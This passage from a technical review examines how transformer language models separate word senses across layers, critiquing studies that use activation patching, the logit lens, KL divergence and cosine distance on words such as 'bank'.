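Ait Hou and Hwa found more direct evidence that feed-forward steps take part in disambiguation. They identified neurons that respond differently to a word's senses and disabled them. Accuracy at distinguishing senses fell by 8 percentage points, compared with less than 1 point when they disabled neurons that did not respond to sense. Disabling the neurons for the financial sense of "bank" made the model worse at predicting sentences about financial institutions but did not affect its predictions for sentences about rivers.

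Attention could still begin the separation, because feed-forward neurons can respond to a difference once it exists. The depth of this process also varies between words. Ait Hou and Hwa plotted the 30 words whose similarity across senses varied most in GPT-2. Most of these words were least similar across senses in the middle layers, but the exact layer differed considerably.

### Context that arrives too late

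A word's hidden state may contain the right sense and still not influence the answer, because later tokens can only use the state at certain layers. Attention at layer 10 reads the states that layer 9 produced, so it cannot use anything that "bank" gains at layer 15. *Racing Thoughts* (Lepori, Mozer and Ghandeharioun, 2024) proposes that many errors arise this way. It calls this the race conditions hypothesis, after a software fault in which parallel processes finish in the wrong order.

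In one test, the speaker is holding a fishing rod and sees a bank, and the model has to determine whether the bank is a geographical feature. To get the right answer from "bank", the model has to move information from "fishing rod" to "bank" before the question tokens draw on "bank". If they do so too early, they may get the financial sense, and a later correction at "bank" will not reach them.

The main experiments used a chat version of Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters and 42 layers. For each of 20 ambiguous words, the researchers wrote cues for two senses and asked the model about both. It got credit only if it answered "yes" to one question and "no" to the other, so random guessing would score 25%. Without distractions, the model was almost always correct. With three unrelated Wikipedia sentences in the prompt, it scored 50% in the setting they studied most closely.

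The hypothesis predicts a critical window, a range of layers in which the question tokens receive the necessary information. The tokens after the ambiguous word attended to it most strongly in the middle layers. The model's preference for "yes" or "no" at the final token began to distinguish correct answers from errors at around layer 20.

Lepori and colleagues then blocked attention to particular sentences in groups of five layers. Blocking the cue reduced accuracy and blocking the unrelated sentences increased it, but both effects occurred only in roughly the first half of the network. This supports the idea of a window. It doesn't show that the information has to pass through "bank", because blocking the cue also stopped the question tokens from attending to it directly.

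One experiment tested how the ambiguous word changed with depth by copying its hidden state into a different prompt that asked the model to describe it. For "bow" in a sentence about ribbons, the model described a bow and arrow when given the state from layer 6, but a decorative knot when given the state from layer 8. Unrelated sentences delayed this change to the right sense. When the model answered incorrectly, the right sense appeared less often at any layer.

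The strongest evidence comes from experiments that replaced the ambiguous word's state while the model answered the question. Accuracy improved when the replacement came from the same prompt without the unrelated sentences. Backpatching, which copies the word's own state from a later layer into an earlier one, also improved accuracy, by more than 30 percentage points on the ambiguous words.

Backpatching also gives the word extra processing, because its state passes through some layers twice. To test whether this caused the improvement, Lepori and colleagues kept the later state fixed in all the layers between the two points. The gains were similar, which favours the explanation that the right sense had arrived too late.

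The size of the gain is less certain, because the researchers tried many pairs of layers for each question and counted a success if any pair worked. No single pair improved accuracy by as much as 30 points. They also tested random noise, which helped much less even with many attempts. But the noise changed each entry of the vector by only about 1% or 5%, probably much less than replacing the vector with a state from another layer. Larger random changes would have made a fairer comparison.

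They found similar effects for questions about capital cities renamed in the prompt and about the gender of people in various professions. The main results also held in a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and a smaller version of Gemma 2. In the smaller Gemma, which has 26 layers, the window ended near layer 10, again close to the middle. Newer models are much stronger, so the error rates are out of date, but the order of processing still limits any decoder of this kind.

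In Pythia-410M, the state of "lamb" matches the human ratings best after layer 24, the last one. No later token can use that state, because no attention step follows. It serves only to predict the token right after "lamb". If a question about the lamb follows, the model has to answer it using states from earlier layers, which match the ratings less well.

Lepori and colleagues suggest adding connections that carry information from late layers back to early ones. They don't consider backpatching practical yet, because someone has to know in advance which word and layers to change. A model may also be able to get around the problem by writing out its reasoning. If it writes "the bank is a riverbank" before answering, those words enter the network at layer 0, and every layer can use them when processing later tokens.

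### Change as the sentence grows

Hidden states can also change as the model receives more of the sentence. Let h(ℓ, t) be the state of a word at layer ℓ after the model has received t words. A layer-wise trajectory tracks this state as ℓ increases with t fixed, while an incremental trajectory tracks it as t increases with ℓ fixed. In a decoder, the incremental trajectory is constant because later words cannot change the state of an earlier one. In an encoder, researchers can trace an incremental trajectory by rerunning the model each time they add a word.

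Madureira, Kahardipraja and Schlangen (2024), in *When Only Time Will Tell*, measured how a word's final-layer state changes in BERT and other encoders as later words are added. Even in sentences that required no reinterpretation, adding the next word moved the state by an average cosine distance of 0.34 to 0.39. The word after that moved it by only about 0.1. A change in the state therefore doesn't by itself show that the model has revised the word's meaning, just as a distance between two uses of "lamb" doesn't by itself show that the model has separated the senses.

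For this reason, they compared each ambiguous sentence with a similar one that needed no revision. In "This is the public service", the word "public" first seems to be a noun and then turns out to describe "service". Adding "service" moved the final-layer state of "public" by 0.41, while adding a comma moved it by 0.34. The extra change appeared at every layer but was largest in the middle ones.

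They also used garden-path sentences, which lead readers to an interpretation they later have to correct. In "The professor noticed the grant gained more attention", the professor seems to have noticed the grant until the reader reaches "gained". Before that point, BERT's state for "noticed" was farther from its final value than in a version with "that" after "noticed". One word after "gained", this difference had almost disappeared. The difference was largest at layer 9 of 12, so the effect of a new word depends on the layer and on the word's position in the sentence.

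GPT-2 can't revise its states in this way. Madureira and colleagues instead compared its states in ambiguous sentences with those in versions that made the structure clear from the start. The states differed in the middle layers but were nearly identical in the last layer. Madureira and colleagues interpret this as the final states losing the distinction, but cosine distances are unreliable in GPT-2's last layer because even random words look very similar there. In OPT, another decoder, the difference remained.

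Storer and Zimmerman (2026), in *Contextual trajectory and incremental contextual displacement*, tested whether the order of these changes contains useful information. After each added word, they recorded how far and in what direction a token's vector had moved in RoBERTa's final output. A classifier trained on the movements of the special token at the start of the text distinguished garden-path sentences from clear versions with 98.5% accuracy. Using the movements of the first ordinary word instead gave 97.8%.

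When Storer and Zimmerman shuffled the order of the movements and retrained the classifier, accuracy fell to about 56%. They take this as evidence that the classifier had relied on the characteristic path of a misreading and its correction. The result shows that order matters, but the clear versions often contain an extra word, such as "that", in a predictable place, so shuffling removes information about that word's position as well as any sign of reinterpretation. A stronger control would add an equally predictable word to both versions without changing which one misleads the reader.

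## Late layers of decoders: closer representations, diverging predictions

The last layers of a decoder prepare each hidden state to predict the next token. The vectors for two uses of "bank" could therefore become more similar while the predictions made from them become more different. Scott and colleagues reported this pattern in GPT-2 Small (12 layers), Llama-3.2-3B (28) and Qwen2.5-32B (64). They concluded that late layers preserve the distinction between senses in a form that cosine distance captures poorly. Part of this conclusion follows from how decoders work, but their experiments give weaker support for the rest.

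### The logit lens and KL divergence

The logit lens, described earlier, applies a model's output step to the hidden state h(ℓ) of an earlier layer. The step normalizes this state, which brings it to a standard length, and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W. The softmax function then converts the resulting scores, the logits z, into probabilities:

z = W · norm(h(ℓ))

p_i = exp(z_i) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

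The logit lens can fail in earlier layers, as the results for Pythia suggested. In one example from *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023), it gives no interpretable predictions before layer 21 of GPT-Neo-2.7B, which has 32 layers. The tuned lens fixes this by applying a trained transformation to each layer's vectors before decoding them. Scott and colleagues kept the logit lens because they thought the tuned lens was too likely to bypass intermediate content in favour of the final output.

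To compare the predictions for two uses of a word, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P_i ln(P_i / Q_i)

P_i and Q_i are the probabilities of token i in the first and second sentences. The divergence is 0 if the predictions are identical. It is large when tokens that are likely in the first sentence are very unlikely in the second. Swapping P and Q can change its value.

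### Distances and predictions in three decoders

Scott and colleagues started with 190 sentence pairs for homonyms and 97 for polysemous words that have gained a newer meaning, such as "mouse" and "cloud". Claude Sonnet 4.5 drafted the sentences, and the researchers edited them. They kept pairs whose next-token predictions had a KL divergence above 0.5, which left 156 to 167 homonym pairs and 86 to 94 polyseme pairs, depending on the model.

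The table gives results for homonyms. The GPT-2 figures are means. The others are medians, and their KL columns contain ranks between 0 and 1, because some divergences in the last layers were infinite.

| Model | Distance, early | Middle | Late | KL, early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.069 | 0.215 | 0.167 | 2.08 | 10.70 | 16.45 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.46 | 0.82 |
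| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.53 | 0.89 |

In all three models, the cosine distance between the two uses rose and then partly fell, while the KL divergence kept rising. The pattern was the same for polysemes. In GPT-2, for example, their cosine distance rose from 0.064 to 0.188, then fell to 0.153. Most of these words have a technological or slang sense alongside an older one, so the result may not extend to words like "lamb".

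Scott and colleagues chose the boundaries between early, middle and late layers after looking at their first results, which makes a peak in the middle group more likely. Their figures don't support their claim that predictions differ most where representations are closest, because distances in the early layers are as small as in the late layers in Llama and smaller in the other two models. In Qwen, the distance rose again at the last layer, to 0.50.

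The cosine distance between the two sets of logits also fell in the late layers of Llama, from 0.65 to 0.55, and Qwen, from 0.71 to 0.61. In GPT-2 it kept rising, reaching 0.101, then 0.290, then 0.410 for polysemes. The late decline in GPT-2's distances therefore depends on comparing hidden states rather than logits. This fits Timkey and van Schijndel's finding that the few dimensions that dominate cosine similarity in GPT-2's last layer have almost no influence on its predictions.

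### How a small angle can change a prediction

In a toy example, hidden states have two entries and the vocabulary has two tokens, "account" and "erosion". The output matrix multiplies the second entry by 20 to get the logit for "account" and by −20 to get the logit for "erosion". The first entry affects neither logit.

At a middle layer, the two uses of "bank" have the states (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.6, 0.8). Their cosine distance is 0.72, but the predictions depend only on the second entry, which is the same in both states, so the KL divergence is 0. At a late layer, the states are (0.995, 0.1) and (0.995, −0.1). They are only about 11 degrees apart, a cosine distance of 0.02. But the logits are 2 and −2 for the first use and −2 and 2 for the second, so the probability of "account" is 98% in one sentence and 2% in the other, and the KL divergence is 3.9.

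All four vectors have length one, so the change comes only from their directions. Cosine distance weights every direction equally, while the output matrix amplifies some and removes others. A model could therefore bring the representations of two senses closer and still make very different predictions from the remaining difference, as Scott and colleagues propose.

A comment on *interpreting gpt*, a blog post about the logit lens, suggests one reason for this change in late layers, a trade-off between keeping the current token's representation and producing the next token's. Losing information about the current word could bring the representations of its two uses closer together. But information about different next words would move them apart, so the trade-off alone doesn't predict that they get closer.

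Vector length can also affect the KL divergence if the logit lens omits normalization. Doubling the lengths of the two late vectors in the example leaves their cosine distance at 0.02 but doubles the logits, which raises the divergence from 3.9 to 8.0. Scott and colleagues describe multiplying the hidden state by the unembedding matrix but do not mention normalizing it first.

Their numbers suggest that they omitted normalization. If GPT-2 were certain of the next token in one sentence, a divergence of 16.45 would mean that it gave the same token a probability of about one in 14 million in the other. Ordinary predictions after "bank" shouldn't differ that much, since many of the same words can follow either sense. Omitting normalization would also explain why late predictions in Llama and Qwen became so close to certain that some divergences were infinite. Without normalization, the divergence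 could rise with depth even if the angle between the two uses stayed the same, because hidden states grow longer. The steady rise is therefore weak evidence that later layers distinguish the senses better.

### Swapping hidden states between sentences

The second experiment used activation patching, which doesn't depend on the logit lens. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on explaining such methods to non-experts, describes it as three runs of the model. In the first, the model processes a source sentence, and the researcher saves the hidden state at one layer and position. In the second, the model processes the target sentence normally, and in the third it does so again with the saved state replacing one of the target sentence's hidden states. If the prediction shifts towards that of the source sentence, the saved state was enough to cause the shift.

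Scott and colleagues swapped the ambiguous word's state in both directions at every layer and counted how many of the ten most likely next tokens matched those of the source sentence. The table gives this overlap for homonyms, with a slash separating the two directions.

| Model | Early | Middle | Late |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 34% / 34% | 79% / 77% | 97% / 96% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 28% / 34% | 73% / 78% | 95% / 96% |
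| Qwen2.5-32B | 23% / 24% | 66% / 69% | 95% / 95% |

For polysemes, the late overlap was between 93% and 97%.

They also calculated a ratio that they call swap effectiveness:

swap effectiveness = KL(P_swap‖P_original) / KL(P_swap‖P_source)

In GPT-2, the median ratio for homonyms rose from less than 0.2 in the early layers to more than 800 in the late ones. Such large values can exaggerate the effect because the denominator, the remaining divergence from the source, approaches zero as the swap succeeds. If the numerator is 2, a remaining divergence of 0.2 gives a ratio of 10 and one of 0.002 gives 1,000, although both swaps have transferred most of the prediction. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) instead subtracts the divergence after patching from the divergence before it. If the divergence before patching is also 2, the same two swaps give 1.8 and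 1.998.

### Where the cue comes and where the model predicts

One example printed for this experiment is the pair "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing". The sentences are identical up to and including "bank", so a decoder has the same hidden state for "bank" in both at every layer, and swapping that state between them would change nothing.

This pair does not appear in the supplementary list of patching sentences. The "bank" pair in that list is "The steep bank holds the water" and "The local bank holds my money", where the cue comes before "bank". Most of the other pairs also have different words before the target. The published example is therefore misleading, but it does not invalidate the results.

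The logit lens experiment included pairs with this problem. All three models' final sets contain the pair "I need a pen for writing" and "I need a pen for pigs", whose distance at "pen" must be zero at every layer. The pair still passed the test for different next-token predictions, so that test must have used a later position, probably the end of the sentence.

Scott and colleagues report that they swapped states at the target word in the patching experiment, but not where they read the predictions. The results suggest that they read them at the same word, because the overlap rose to about 95% in the late layers. If they had read them at the end of the sentence, the overlap should have fallen back in those layers. Late swaps would have had little effect there, because few attention steps remain to carry the state of "bank" to later words.

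If this is right, late swaps had to succeed. The prediction at "bank" depends only on the final hidden state at "bank", so replacing that state with the one from the source sentence reproduces the source sentence's prediction exactly. If the swap happens one layer earlier, only the last layer's additions can still differ from the source run. Late swaps therefore succeed in both directions because of the architecture, and would do so with any word.

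The same fact supports part of the conclusion without an experiment. If a decoder makes different predictions at two uses of "bank", the final hidden states must differ in a way that affects the predictions, however small their cosine distance.

The middle layers are more informative, because many layers remain that could move the prediction back towards that of the original sentence. The overlap there was 66% to 79%, so the target word's state already contained much of what determined the prediction. The overlap of 23% to 34% in the early layers may reflect no effect, since Scott and colleagues had selected pairs whose top ten predictions already overlapped by less than 40%.

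Even a successful swap in the middle layers doesn't show which layer separated the senses, because a state copied from one layer includes the effects of all the layers before it (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (2024) gives an example from its study of whether Llama-3.1-8B answers from the context or from prior knowledge. Swaps of the whole residual stream suggested that the model had settled this by layer 16, but other experiments were needed to identify the attention steps in layers 13 to 16 that brought in the relevant information.

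### Pairs with very different predictions

For the patching experiment, Scott and colleagues required a KL divergence above 1 as well as the low overlap in top predictions. They also needed the target word at the same position in both sentences. This left 66 to 86 homonym pairs and 25 to 36 polyseme pairs.

Selecting pairs with different outputs is reasonable for finding where the difference arises, because a swap can't transfer a difference that doesn't exist. But it excludes cases where the model failed to distinguish the senses or where both senses allow similar next words. The results therefore don't show how often decoders separate senses in their predictions.

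The selection also favours differences that have little to do with sense. In most of the homonym pairs retained for at least one model, the two uses differ in part of speech. For example, "arm" is a noun in "She broke her arm playing soccer" and a verb in "They decided to arm the guards". The noun can end the sentence or be followed by a preposition, while the verb needs an object. Swapping the state of "arm" transfers the meaning, this grammatical information, and anything else the state contains about the earlier words.

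For this reason, Heimersheim and Nanda advise changing only the property of interest between the two sentences. "The steep bank" and "The local bank" come closer to this than the two uses of "arm". A useful control would swap the states of "bank" between "The local bank" and "The nearby bank". If sense causes the effect, this swap should change the prediction much less than a swap between different senses.

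### The missing same-sense comparison

The cosine distances between different senses also need to be compared with distances between uses of the same sense, because any two uses of a word might move apart in the middle layers and then move closer together in later ones.

Scott and colleagues ran a related control in Llama, comparing the same word in reordered sentences, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". Homonyms were farther apart than these pairs at every layer. The table gives the median distances, with the difference between them in the last column.

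| Llama layers | Homonyms | Reordered sentences | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 0.483 | 0.113 | 0.370 |
| Middle | 0.546 | 0.223 | 0.323 |
| Late | 0.482 | 0.190 | 0.292 |

The words in reordered sentences also moved apart in the middle layers and then partly came back together, although most of them kept their meaning. Subtracting their distances from those of the homonyms removes the middle peak and leaves a difference that falls steadily from early to late layers. At least some of the rise and fall in distance therefore seems to be common to words in general.

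The control is still too easy a comparison because its sentences share nearly all their words, while the homonym sentences usually differ in wording and topic. If two sentences differed that much but used "bank" in the same sense, the two uses would probably be farther apart than the two uses of "cat". Some control sentences are also nonsensical, such as "I put the cabinet in the dishes", which makes their distances harder to interpret.

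The distances aren't corrected for anisotropy either. Scott and colleagues argue that this makes the middle peak more convincing, because anisotropy in decoders is highest in the middle layers and should bring all vectors closer together there. But the measures that show this pattern of anisotropy are weak evidence about the cosine between ordinary words. Measured by cosine, random words in GPT-2 are also farthest apart in the middle layers, so anisotropy could produce a curve like the one for homonyms.

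The English D-scores, which do include same-sense pairs, give independent support for a late decline in Llama and Qwen but not in GPT-2.

Marques and colleagues cite Scott and colleagues' findings as a reason to report their own silhouette coefficients at every layer, because the final layer alone could hide a peak in the middle layers. The silhouette would also provide the missing comparison between uses of the same sense, but researchers would need several sentences for each sense of each word.

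### Zeroing a layer

In a third experiment, Scott and colleagues set the residual stream to zero at one layer and measured how much the distances shrank in later layers. GPT-2 lost nearly all of its separation when the zeroed layer was in the first half of the network, but only about 10% when it was in the late layers. Qwen lost all of its separation when the zeroed layer was anywhere up to about layer 30, and about 5% when it was near the end. Llama lost only about 8% for early layers, 14% for middle layers and 4% for late ones, yet the KL divergence between its predictions fell by 95% to 100% whichever layer was zeroed.

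They took these results as evidence that the models depend on different layers to separate senses. However, if the experiment set the residual stream to zero at all positions, both sentences would continue from the same state, and no later layer could tell them apart. GPT-2's near-total loss would then be inevitable, so it would not show that its early layers are especially important.

One possible explanation for Llama's small loss is that the experiment zeroed only the target word. Earlier words would then keep their own states, and later attention steps could restore a difference by bringing in information from them.

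Another possibility involves bias terms, constants that some models add after multiplying by a matrix. Llama has none, so if its whole residual stream is zero at one layer, it stays zero at every later layer. The cosine between two zero vectors is 0/0, so the reported distance depends on how the software handles this case. All the logits would be zero, so the model would give every token the same probability in both sentences and the KL divergence would vanish, much as it did in the experiment. GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 have bias terms, so their streams would become non-zero again but would be identical in the two sentences, with a distance of zero.

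This second explanation could account for the contrast between Llama and Qwen, for which Scott and colleagues found no clear architectural reason. But it doesn't explain why GPT-2 and Qwen lost so little when the experiment zeroed a late layer, since a complete erasure should have removed the separation in those models too. Until someone establishes exactly what the experiment zeroed and how it averaged the results, the percentages are weak evidence of which layers the models depend on.

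Zeroing is a crude intervention. Heimersheim and Nanda note that zero has no special meaning for an activation and ablation tends to push a model further from its normal operation than patching does. They recommend patching in most situations.

### Fifteen word pairs in *Trajectory Geometry*

Pandey, Singh and Mahdid (2026), in *Trajectory Geometry of Transformer Representations Across Layers*, measured the distance between paired contexts such as "river bank" and "savings bank". They tested 15 pairs in GPT-2 Small, TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) and Qwen2.5-1.5B. The distance grew up to the last layer in all three models, with no late decline.

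The difference in pooling probably matters most. Scott and colleagues used the hidden state of the ambiguous word alone. Pandey and colleagues describe averaging the states of all the tokens in a prompt, although another passage in their paper describes using a single token for some target words. An average includes the cue, so "river" and "savings" contribute directly to the distance, and differences between later words in the two sentences can increase it. The layer 0 distance of 0.11 in GPT-2 suggests that Pandey and colleagues did average the tokens, since the embedding of "bank" alone would differ between the two contexts only in its position.

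Pandey and colleagues also used a different distance measure, Euclidean distance, which can grow as vectors get longer. They say that the GPT-2 distances are in "normalized space" but do not define this for the word pairs. If they scaled every vector to length one, as they did for another measure, vector length can't explain the growth. A Euclidean distance d then corresponds to a cosine distance of d²/2, so 0.11 and 0.67 become 0.006 and 0.224, and growth of about 6-fold becomes about 37-fold.

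Pandey and colleagues give the increase from 0.11 to 0.67 as 5.6-fold, but dividing the two numbers gives 6.1. Rounding can't explain the difference, because the lowest ratio compatible with the rounded values is about 5.8. An average of the 15 separate ratios could differ from the ratio of the averages, but the paper doesn't describe such a calculation. The caption of the accompanying plot gives slightly different values, 0.103 and 0.666, and a 6.5-fold increase "in mock data". If the plotted curves come from invented data, they are not evidence about any model.

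The study is also inconsistent about where the separation begins. In the text, the distance in GPT-2 increases from about layer 5 (42% of the way through its 12 layers), but in the summary the increase starts at about 22%. With these problems and only 15 pairs, the study is weak evidence against a late decline. A direct test would apply both methods to the same sentences, once for the target word and once for the average of all tokens.

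### Prompted ratings and internal similarities

Scott and colleagues suggest that late reconvergence explains an earlier result in *Lost in Disambiguation* (Capone, Auriemma and colleagues, 2024). That study asked three chat models with 7 or 8 billion parameters about word meanings in 236 of Haber and Poesio's sentence pairs, and compared their answers with the similarity of the models' hidden states.

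Capone and colleagues asked each model to copy the two sentences, explain how similar the target word's uses were, and rate the similarity from 1 to 100. They took the target word's hidden states from the copied sentences, because in the original prompt each word's state could not reflect the words after it. They tested the last layer and an average of the last four. The table gives rank correlations, with similarities computed from the last layer.

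| Model | Ratings and people | Similarities and people | Ratings and similarities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 0.404 | −0.020 | 0.042 |
| Gemma-1.1-7B | 0.446 | 0.001 | 0.056 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.616 | 0.110 | 0.118 |

The models' ratings followed human judgments moderately well, but their internal similarities were almost unrelated to either. Averaging the last four layers did not help. Eighteen pairs had no human ratings, so Capone and colleagues assigned them values near 0 for homonyms and near 1 for the same sense in similar contexts. Without these pairs, the correlations between model and human ratings fell to between 0.333 and 0.583, but the models' ratings still matched human judgments better than their internal similarities did.

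Anisotropy doesn't seem to explain the result. The average cosine between random tokens in the last layer was 0.746 in Gemma, 0.228 in Llama and 0.137 in Mistral, yet the similarities fitted human ratings poorly in all three models.

Late reconvergence doesn't fully explain the near-zero correlation either. A rank correlation depends only on the order of the pairs, so it would stay the same if every distance shrank by the same proportion. To bring it close to zero, late layers would have to reorder the pairs, and the average distances that Scott and colleagues report don't show whether this happens.

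The copying task suggests another explanation. While copying "The newspaper fired its editor in chief", the model has to predict "fired" at "newspaper", but in another sentence a different word follows "newspaper". The final hidden states may therefore mainly reflect the next word to copy, which would fit the decline that Liu and colleagues found in the higher layers of Llama 2. Capone and colleagues could test both explanations by calculating the correlation at every layer. A strong correlation in the middle layers would show that the poor fit comes from their choice of layer.

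More recent work suggests that behaviour and hidden states can match more closely. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) ran more than 17.5 million trials on eight chat models, using a vocabulary of 5,000 words. In some trials the models chose which words were most similar, and in others they gave free associations. The similarity choices matched the hidden states substantially better than the free associations did, and also helped to predict hidden-state similarities for words left out of the analysis. The experiment compared different words rather than two senses of one word, but it shows that the match depends on the task as well as the layer.
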